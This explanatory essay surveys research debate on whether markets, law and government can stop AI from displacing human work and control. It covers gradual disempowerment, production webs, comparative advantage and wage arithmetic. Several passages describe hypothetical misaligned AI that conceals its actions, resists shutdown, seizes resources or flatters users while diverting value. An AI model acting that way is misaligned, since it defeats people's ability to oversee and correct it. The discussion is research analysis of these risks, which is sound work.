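# Will institutions prevent machines from displacing human labour and control?

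## What outcome is feared, and what are institutions meant to prevent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the robots they run already do some paid work, and they may come to do nearly all of it more cheaply than people. Some researchers fear that most people will then be unable to earn a living, that machines will make most of the decisions that shape society, and that markets, law and government will not prevent this. It could happen without war or malice if firms, ministries and households each choose machines because they are cheaper or better.

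In this debate, "machines" means AI systems and robots as substitutes for human work. "Displacement" means that these machines replace people in paid work or in decision-making. "Institutions" means the lasting arrangements that steer collective outcomes, mainly markets, firms, law, government and culture.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, during which they could see each other's reasoning. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for both "inequality and unemployment" and "power centralization". A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a low threshold for economic harm because an ordinary recession in a large country costs more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International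 AI Safety Report 2026*, found that economists disagree about the effects on pay and employment. Some predict modest effects, while others expect both to fall substantially if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

### The two halves of the claim

In the feared outcome, people cannot earn enough in wages to live on, and machines make most of the important decisions, such as what a firm builds, who gets a loan and what a new law says. Either could happen without the other.

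If machines did all the work in a country, but every household owned shares in them and elected politicians could change their orders or switch them off, nobody would earn a wage but people would still be in charge. Retired people already live a little like this, with pensions, savings and a vote. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will no longer earn wages, but he expects the income to go to the small fraction of humans who own the machines. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that pay could eventually fall below what a person needs to survive, but it limits this claim to wages and notes that people might live well on other income.

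People can also lose control while keeping paid work. A delivery app sets a courier's route, prices each trip and determines when he is dropped from the platform, but he still gets paid. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes something like this for a whole economy. People go on working and saving among themselves, while a separate machine economy accumulates its own capital and grows so much faster that the human share of the total shrinks towards nothing. Inequality among the humans might even decline. The scenario depends on the machines respecting human property.

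*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the political version, in which people keep their votes and formal authority after actual power has moved to automated processes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this kind of loss as an endpoint distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In that outcome, people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes, which means they have no realistic way of getting it back.

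### Where income and influence come from

Most working-age people live mainly on what they earn from work. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 of it goes to the bakers, the labour share is 60%. A baker who owns the shop earns income from both work and capital. The International Labour Organization's series, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), therefore counts only the part of a self-employed person's earnings that pays for work.

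Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that a different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, stood at 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Because the measures differ, the 3.3-point gap between the figures does not mean that workers' share collapsed between the two quarters.

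The labour share can fall while wages rise. Suppose a bakery earns $100 and pays its bakers $60. It then buys an oven that raises its earnings to $300, and pays the bakers $90. Their share has halved, but their pay has gone up by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would similarly lower the labour share and raise average wages. The feared outcome lies further along, when the bakery has no use for bakers at any wage they could live on.

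Capital, the second source of income, means assets that yield income for their owners, such as shares, land, a flat let to tenants or a delivery van. Machines fit this definition awkwardly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls them "artificial labour" because they do tasks that would otherwise need a worker, yet people can own them, accumulate them and make more of them. If a firm replaces its accountant with software it owns, the money that used to be the accountant's salary goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers if competition forces prices down.

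The third source is transfers, such as state pensions, unemployment benefit and charity. They all depend on somebody else's continued willingness to pay.

Influence has its own sources, which overlap with these. Citizens vote for governments, shareholders vote at company meetings, and workers can stop working. Labour leverage is the influence people have because others need their work and they can withhold it. Train drivers use it when they strike. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots, argues similarly that employers who own robots rely less on workers and have less reason to respond to what workers want.

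Workers can also lose leverage without being replaced by machines. Elise Gould, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, attributed the shrinking American labour share mainly to workers' weak leverage. Common Dreams dates the start of that decline to around 1970 and links it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes.

Unlike strikes, votes and shares do not depend on anyone needing the holder's work, so people would formally keep them even if wages ended. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether votes and shares would still give people power once they had no leverage as workers.

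### Acting through others

Owners and voters usually have others act for them. Economists call the person for whom a task is done the principal, and the person who does it, with some freedom of action, the agent. When a car owner hires a mechanic, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. Only the mechanic knows whether the brakes needed replacing. Whatever the mechanic gains from knowing more, beyond the pay needed to get the job done, is an agency rent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this framework to AI systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

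A principal does not have to be cleverer than the agent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire managers for the family fortune, and he doubts that the child would be better off hiring less clever ones.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A travel assistant would be misaligned in a small way if it was told to find the cheapest flight and booked a journey that meant sleeping in an airport for two nights. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In serious cases, a system would conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing the wrong aim.

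Writers disagree about how much the feared outcome depends on misalignment. Davidson thinks the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI did what it was told.

The disempowerment in that paper's title can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment is losing share of influence while remaining comfortable. A family whose income doubles while its neighbours' income rises tenfold eats better than before but is outbid for every house on its own street. Absolute disempowerment is being unable to meet basic needs, such as buying food. The usual historical example is the English aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post, pointed out that people generally don't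 regret the aristocrats' loss of influence. Duvenaud tells the same story to Wiblin as a warning, and believes the aristocrats also ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

He also describes how the relative kind could turn into the absolute kind. People live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling around them. Eventually some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, runs short, and people whose incomes have grown more slowly than its price can no longer afford it.

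### How this differs from a revolt or a coup

In an older picture of AI catastrophe, people lose control suddenly. Hanson says Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, fears that a small and obscure AI might improve itself very fast and take over the world after one weekend. In another version, many machines seize people's property by force. People could also lose control gradually, without any such seizure. MIT Technology Review's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth* describes a mild version in which machines slowly fit into the social positions people used to hold, and nations, cities and firms need not change much. Bengio and colleagues call the sudden kind "active" loss of control and the gradual kind "passive", where people come to rely on AI for decisions and gradually lose their own control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the passive kind as losing control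 of existing systems people care about, not only of the AIs.

In a coup, some people use AI to take power from others. *Embodied AI* raises the possibility of a coup carried out with robots. A coup is an extreme case of power concentration, in which a few people gain the power that many lose, but power can also concentrate without one. Davidson describes elites who let markets and competition run their course, so everyone else loses influence without anyone breaking a law. Some humans end up with power in both cases, whereas the full version of the gradual story leaves no humans in power.

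One of these routes can lead to another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, expects a slow decline in human control that could end in an abrupt phase, for instance when an automated police system starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off. Duvenaud's best guess is that society will go partway down the gradual route before a faster takeover.

### What "prevent" could mean

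The most demanding role for institutions is to stop displacement. A law might reserve certain jobs for people, or a government might slow the spread of machines. Bengio and colleagues list measures that include pacing deployment so that workers can adapt and favouring AI that creates new tasks for people.

Alternatively, institutions could keep people in charge, whether people or machines do the work. A usable test, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is whether people can still challenge decisions, revise objectives and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They need not make every decision themselves, since nobody who runs anything large does so now. A shop owner who leaves the till to a manager is still in charge if she can read the books and dismiss him.

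Or institutions could do no more than keep people provided for, with enough income from some source to live decently.

Preventing displacement, keeping control and providing for people are separate aims, and a policy can achieve one without the others. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of assets that would gain from AI, but only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. This insurance would not save any jobs or give its holders more say over the machines, but if enough people held it and the insurers paid, nobody would starve. A law requiring a human signature on every machine decision would preserve some jobs, but it would leave control with the machine wherever the signer did not understand what they were signing.

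People also disagree about what institutions should prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes two possible aims for a world where machines outdo people at almost everything. One is to find an arrangement in which people still keep effective control, and the other is to accept losing control and try to make the result good. He considers the second extremely hard. Davidson thinks that if AI is well aligned, handing decisions over to it could be very good and could even increase people's effective control, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. In his view, an institution that let machines replace human decision-makers would not necessarily have failed.

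### Workers and shareholders

Both sides compare the future economy to a company, where workers do the work and shareholders own the firm, but they assign these roles differently.

In one version, machines do the work and humans are the shareholders. During an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors admitted to having very little sense of what their own stocks were doing. A reader agreed but found this reassuring, since companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway and people are happy to buy the shares. On this view, humans could understand almost nothing of what their machines did and still collect most of the surplus. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) describes the same future, with humanity as a rentier class living on what it owns. He argues that this could happen, but not by default.

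In the other version, some people own the shares and most have only their work. In his Quillette essay, Hanson divides the world into the AIs themselves, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everybody else. Almost everyone alive today is in the last group. He expects that group's wealth to fall relative to the others' as AI becomes more valuable. If the change came suddenly, its members could lose most of what they have, along with the ability to earn a living wage.

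It matters whether "humans" means owners or workers, because the same event can look good for one group and terrible for the other. When a firm replaces a thousand clerks with software, the clerks lose their pay, while the shareholders lose nothing and may be richer. "All the income will go to humans" is true whether eight billion people receive it or eight thousand do. Many people are both workers and owners, through a pension fund or a few shares. For a clerk who owns shares, what matters is whether they pay anywhere near the salary she lost to the software.

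## Why might institutions fail to prevent it, and why might they succeed?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Duvenaud and three others, makes the fullest case that institutions would fail. The authors argue that institutions serve people largely because institutions need people. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they get paid, and she can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. None of them has to care about her. The authors worry about what happens to her once nobody wants her work.

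### The argument in six steps

The argument begins with the claim that the economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this will continue.

The authors give two reasons why institutions serve people's interests. First, people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a firm or buying from its rival. Second, institutions depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to school them and keep them healthy even when no election is near. The authors think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

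Third, if machines did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken together. A firm would lose nothing if people it didn't need went on strike, and a boycott would do little harm if those taking part had little money to spend. Citizens could still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI systems for advice on what the law is and how to change it.

Fourth, institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines may be better than people at earning those rewards. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gives the example of short online videos made to attract clicks. Viewers often regret watching them, and the makers know this, but anyone who makes something longer and more useful loses viewers. If every video-maker had an obedient AI, there would be more such videos.

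The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so the displacement of people by machines in one can spread to the others. If this happens in all three, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

Being needed has often protected people poorly. Plantation owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them appallingly. The authors accept that states have seized property and committed genocide while still relying on people. They claim only that this reliance limited how badly states could treat people, because a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The argument holds as long as dependence stopped rulers from doing worse, which seems likely.

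The step in which the economy stops needing workers is a forecast. The paper puts the share of American output paid to workers at around 60% for over a century. Recent figures are lower, about half on one measure, but an economy that pays half its income to workers still needs them.

### Four pressures to adopt machines

The authors expect competition to push firms towards machines. A company whose managers check every investment decision is slower than a rival that lets software decide, and if the software also decides better, the careful company may go under. Duvenaud thinks this would happen even if everyone preferred to keep humans in charge. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people, he says, putting a human surgeon in charge would look like handing a child the scalpel.

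*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe a later stage in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals close faster. Critch and Russell call the result a "production web". Once the web could run without human workers or customers, its firms would have no commercial reason to protect people.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both, and shows that competition can displace workers gradually or suddenly. In the gradual case, firms use both and reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In the sudden case, the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, and the all-human firms can all go out of business at once when machine production becomes cheaper. Their staff might have no warning, because their jobs would have been unaffected until then.

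Before that, people may lose work to others who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and machines. A copywriter might lose her clients to someone who accepts whatever the assistant drafts. A person would still have the job, but the work might no longer express what that person values.

Machines are also easier to multiply than workers. A new surgeon takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy a program as soon as it has the computers to run it, and the copy can work all night. Investors therefore have a reason to back firms that can grow by buying computers instead of hiring.

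The law adds to the cost of employing people. Employers have to pay at least the minimum wage, contribute to social security and meet safety standards, and workers pay income tax on their wages. Few equivalent duties apply to software. This is probably the easiest pressure to change, since a legislature could tax machines or reduce the taxes and duties on employment.

The last pressure comes from the expectation that machines will take over. If students think machines will soon do all translation, they study something else, and universities close their translation courses. Ten years later translators are scarce, so clients use machines even for jobs a good translator would have done better. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that organisations need skilled people to understand and repair the systems that replace their colleagues. It also warns that governments competing over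 AI may see slowing down to preserve those skills as a sign of weakness.

This explains why people might lose their work, but not why they would lose what they own. Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner can stay competitive by telling her machines to make as much money as possible and never checking on them.

### How one loss could cause another

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Parliaments regulate companies and voters dismiss ministers, so a healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly lobby for permission to replace more of them, and pay for advertising that presents the change as progress. If it worked, they would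 have more money to spend on further lobbying and advertising.

Even a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everybody an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The authors call this shifting the burden. People without wages still need an income, so this is not an argument against redistribution, but much more would then depend on the government behaving well.

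Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas used to need people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could become, because a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex and died out. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting its human readers, or even spread among machines alone.

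*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole decline begins with culture. In its account, people whose values have shifted choose different politicians, who regulate the economy differently, which speeds up the adoption of AI and shifts values again. As evidence that this is already happening, it says that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and changed election results. Its only source for this is a 2014 essay, which is weak support for such a large claim.

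The same links could also keep institutions healthy. Davidson argued that people who kept their money would probably keep their influence over culture too, because they would decide what to buy. One of the authors replied that the economy and culture could easily go wrong together, and worried most that people would come to see handing power to AI quickly as good. Davidson agreed that culture might shift that way even if people stayed rich, but said the paper had not made clear to him why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another healthy, given that they start that way. Neither had a way of measuring which effect is stronger. The authors have a good case that a decline would feed on itself once well under way, but a much weaker one that it would start.

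### Christiano's version and Duvenaud's

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a precursor to the work of Kulveit and his colleagues, described a slow loss of control that starts with measurement. It is fairly easy to try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but much harder to help him find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was any good.

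Machines that learn by trial and error would widen this gap. A police force could reduce reported crime without preventing any, and an investor's wealth could grow on paper while her control over real resources shrank. Human reasoning about the future would gradually have less influence, and machines pursuing measurable targets would determine society's direction. In the other half of the essay, some systems learn to expand their own influence, and the breakdown is sudden.

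This scenario assumes that researchers fail at what Christiano calls intent alignment, getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019), he said his median expectation was that researchers would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also explained how a failure could go unnoticed. Developers might train machines to act in ways that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would show nobody being killed and would still look fine after events had moved beyond human understanding.

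Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, answered that such a halfway state would not last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano described how people could lose that power. Once machines do almost everything, almost all those able to reverse the change are machines that do not want it reversed.

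Duvenaud argues that institutions could fail even if alignment succeeded and every AI faithfully served whoever ran it. Good advice would not guarantee cooperation, because people can all see a war coming and still fail to stop it, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that were fully on their side, because such a system could organise a very effective protest. Officials would then keep the full version for themselves and give the public a weaker one.

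He told 80,000 Hours that well-aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, and conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not collect some small rent from the machine economy forever. He expects AI to make the world better at reaching and enforcing agreements, but worries that this may come too late, when people no longer have enough influence to get good terms.

### Hanson's lawful capitalism

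Hanson thinks that existing institutions would handle most of the problem. In his Quillette essay, he says the most likely future is "lawful capitalism" with rapid but gradual change. In that future, many organisations supply many AI systems, and the best systems in each field have several rivals of similar ability. A supplier whose system cheats customers or breaks things will lose business, pay damages and look foolish, so it has good reason to monitor the system and test it in unusual situations, including for deception. The machines end up with roughly the values that suppliers and customers choose.

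He does not find it alarming that machines will outthink individuals, because organisations already do. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have manipulated people for decades. If anything protects people, it is hearing from many competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them.

He also thinks that self-interest, more than kindness, keeps the peace. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their property. They don't, mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because anyone who joined the first such grab might be a target of the next. Machines would have the same reasons not to attack humans and take their property.

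Hanson's case is strongest where a failure is visible and hurts the supplier or its customers. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, for failures that mainly hurt outsiders. But much of what Kulveit and his colleagues fear involves no failure. If a bank replaces its loan officers with software that works perfectly, borrowers get answers sooner, shareholders earn more, and no court would find an injury to compensate. Competition and satisfied customers encourage this kind of displacement.

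Hanson accepts that machines might gradually grow richer than people, because they may be more patient or more productive, or may collect agency rents. People could then live comfortably without being at the centre of civilisation. He notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the machines had earned their position under the rules people now apply to one another, and he does not seem to share the objection. So he and Kulveit disagree about whether such an outcome would be bad as well as whether it is likely.

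### Amazon, China and the chimpanzees

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that existing checks could restrain a dangerous AI. He was reviewing Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. He described human society as a collection of "depraved agents" who keep one another in check. In his view, Amazon has great power and does not share humanity's objectives, yet society more or less directs it towards them. Competition also restrains China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that a dangerous AI would face a world already full of other AI systems, which could be turned against it. People could also intercept its chip supply or fire missiles at its data centres.

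He added that governments are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the covid pandemic, regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although he thought such trials could have brought a vaccine into use six months sooner and given the country running them a huge advantage. Since competition between countries did not overcome caution then, he saw little reason to expect recklessness with AI.

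Replying to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith argued that machines might keep one another in check without leaving people any power. No single human has taken over the world, and human institutions often restrain each other, but this has not given chimpanzees any say. He imagined several evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None could conquer the others, but people would still live in a world arranged around clicks.

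The Amazon example is incomplete because the regulators, rivals and customers who restrain Amazon are people, or organisations of people, about as capable as those who run it. A balance of power protects only those who hold some of the power. Carlsmith thought people could keep their power if they could build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, though he feared this would be too hard or too costly. Without such systems, they would have to rely on other advantages, such as control of computing hardware, existing armies and weaker AI tools. He expected these to delay the loss of power at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

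The vaccine example is better evidence, and Carlsmith granted that it helps. He also mentioned a counterexample, gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. Regulators' caution also does less to limit displacement, because a firm can usually replace its clerks with software without anyone's permission, whereas a company could not sell a covid vaccine until a regulator approved it.

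Aschenbrenner's optimism also depended on timing. He thought AI that could plan strategically would arrive well after other very capable AI, giving people time to gain experience and build tools. He gave strategic planning AI about a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070. Companies now sell agents that make and carry out plans, so that gap looks short.

### Davidson's dilemma

Carlsmith's chimpanzee argument is about machines that seek power against people's wishes. Kulveit and his colleagues say their argument doesn't need that assumption, but Davidson doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if the machines are misaligned, then misaligned AI is the real danger, and gradual disempowerment is one way it could happen. If the machines do what their owners want, he argues, their human owners stay powerful, so humanity as a whole keeps its influence even if most people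 lose theirs.

Davidson argues that where AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and where they do, governments can tax them heavily. Machines may produce nearly all films and ideas, but the humans who have the money still decide which ones sell. A state that doesn't need its citizens' work may neglect them, but a few dozen people would still run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs would lose power in this way, because they are a small group, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He also expects people to respond to problems as they appear. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

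Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the scenario works even if machines do what their developers want and approve of, and handle conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregious. He would concede the point only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution rather than the individuals who lead it, since officials and citizens would both resist a president who made the machines his personal servants. The leaders would then approve decisions without really making them. Davidson asked why they would not foresee this and change the machines' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

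They also disagreed about whether money controls culture. Kulveit claimed that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous accounts, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people who hold ideas that harm them tend to lose influence, so such ideas should not spread far among the powerful.

Another co-author described how leaders could lose power without any misalignment. A leader might accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it pleases with his domain. If enough leaders did this, the others might have to follow to keep up. Leaders could also agree that cooperation would benefit them all but fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

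Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the threat himself. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products for customers. The machines are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and using them is profitable. People adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that nobody need care what happens in twenty years, or that satisfying a machine's wishes is as good a use of resources as any other. Most customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. People who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

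In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use machines that give their owner less than 1% of the value they produce and divert the rest to the machines' own purposes. Rival countries cannot agree to stop because each would need to inspect the other's AI, including its training data and code, and neither will allow that for fear of losing its secrets.

He found this coherent but unlikely. One of his doubts, which resembles Shulman's reply to Christiano, is that mild misalignment should not last with millions of fast AI researchers at work for years. They would be either aligned enough to correct it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the older fear of power-seeking AI. He allowed that mild misalignment might last if alignment became harder as machines became more capable.

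He also sketched a version in which the technical problem is solved but companies decline to offer truthful AI because it would make them look bad. The companies come to believe their own story, and the few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found the arguments for this better than he had expected, but still did not consider it a major threat.

His dilemma is a good argument against the claim that aligned machines would disempower every human being, but a clerk with no shares gains nothing from Xi Jinping remaining in charge. The dilemma also assumes that firms would use a solution to alignment once someone found it. One of the paper's authors expects safer systems to perform much worse, so that competing firms would keep using misaligned ones anyway. Whether machines were aligned in practice would then depend partly on competition and regulation,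 which are already in dispute.

### Would people let it happen?

In both the paper and Davidson's reconstruction, most people go along with the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this makes such scenarios implausible. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both accounts extend present trends but assume that people's attitudes won't change, and they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process.

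He says they lack social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people interpret a technology, organise for or against it, and become attached to it or recoil from it. Interpretation can matter more than the facts. In a bank run, for example, depositors who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and it fails. Similarly, workers who expected machines to take their jobs might organise long before it happened, and change the course of AI whether or not they were right. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval of this kind, brought on by the expectation of extremely advanced AI.

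The criticism is only partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers economic mechanisms, including the pressures on firms, and considers resistance. It argues that automated surveillance and police could break up protests before they had any effect, and that companies would try harder to get round a restriction the more it cost them. But it doesn't explain who would resist or when, and the timing could decide the outcome. Workers who strike while firms still need them have leverage they would lack ten years later.

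Jedlička concludes that the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. Some of those outcomes might be worse for most people. For example, a government frightened by unrest might automate its police sooner.

### Which premises survive

The claim that being needed gives people some protection has held up best. Davidson largely accepts it for states and praises the related point about culture. He and Kulveit agree that people would stop earning wages, and Hanson thinks a sudden loss of most jobs is likely enough to insure against. The competition, liability and customer choice that Hanson cites give firms reasons to make machines behave, but no reason to keep human staff once machines do the work better and more cheaply.

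The claim that decline in one institution would spread to the others is plausible but unproven, because the connections between institutions could also help people defend themselves. The claim that everyone would lose power is the weakest. For that to happen with aligned machines, the most powerful people on Earth would have to bargain away their own position or fail to understand it. If machines are mildly misaligned, they would have to stay that way for years while a great many AI researchers tried to fix them.

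A narrower danger is that most people, who live by their work, could lose both their income and their leverage through ordinary, lawful competition while a small number of owners kept theirs. Davidson thinks this is a real risk, and lawsuits and rivalry between AI suppliers would do little to stop it.

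## Could machines leave people unable to earn a living wage?

Firms have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, and wages in rich countries have risen many times over in that period. Anyone who expects the next machines to ruin wages has to explain why earlier machines didn't.

### Why earlier machines raised pay

A man with a shovel moves a few cubic metres of earth a day. With an excavator he moves hundreds, and a builder will pay him more because the excavator is useless without a driver. Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can take the other's place. Excavators substituted for workers with shovels, while complementing the drivers. Other diggers lost their jobs, but foundations became cheaper, so builders put up more buildings and still needed people to wire and plaster them.

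In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why the return on each machine tended to fall and each worker's pay tended to rise as owners accumulated capital. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, but an extra pair of hands is worth a lot in a workshop full of idle hammers. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the bottleneck.

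Farming is the largest case of machines displacing workers. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. The farm workers' descendants went into factories and then offices, mostly for better pay. Each time, people moved from tasks that machines could do to tasks that machines couldn't. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, displaced workers would have no such tasks to move to. New occupations wouldn't help, because machines could do those too from the start.

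### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists usually reply that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or cook 20 meals in an hour, while Ana can write one letter or cook one meal. In the time it takes each of them to cook a meal, the machine could write five letters but Ana could write only one, so she has a comparative advantage in cooking. If she trades a meal for three letters, she gets three letters for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine's owner gets a meal for three letters instead of five.

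The gain may be tiny, though. If the machine costs $2 an hour, it cooks a meal for 10 cents, excluding ingredients, and nobody will pay Ana more than 10 cents for an hour of cooking. Comparative advantage shows only that she does better by trading than by making everything herself. If she has no land, kitchen or tools, she would starve on her own, so she could gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on.

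By the same arithmetic, a scarcity of machines protects Ana's wage. Suppose machines are so scarce that a drug company will pay $400 an hour for one. Taking a machine off drug design to cook then costs $20 a meal, so Ana can charge up to $20 an hour without cooking any better than before. As factories make more machines, firms fill the most valuable uses first, the hourly price of a machine falls, and Ana's maximum wage falls with it.

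Computing power is currently scarce. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although much better chips now exist. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that one human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. On those figures, eight billion brains do about 80,000 times as much computing as all the machines. The figure for computers dates from 2023, and companies have built many data centres since. A machine also doesn't need as much computing power as a brain to do the same job. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic with far less. Still, a shortage of chips could keep people employed for some time after the software to replace them exists.

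### A hundredfold increase in capital

How much extra machines raise wages depends on how easily firms can replace workers with them, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2% more machines per worker if the elasticity is 2, and about 0.5% more if it is 0.5.

A common formula for production keeps this elasticity constant:

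Y = [0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. When K and L both equal 1, output is 1 and labour's share is 60%. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.6 at the start.

Now let capital per worker rise from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so capital enters the bracket as the square root of 100, or 10. The bracket comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6, or 4.6, and output is 4.6 squared, about 21. Labour's share of output is 0.6 out of 4.6, or about 13%. But 13% of 21 is about 2.8, so the wage has risen 4.6-fold from 0.6.

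With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The bracket is then 0.4/100 + 0.6 = 0.604, and output is 1/0.604, or about 1.66. Labour's share rises to 99%, but the wage rises only about 2.7-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the increase | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 99% | 2.7 times as high |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 13% | 4.6 times as high |
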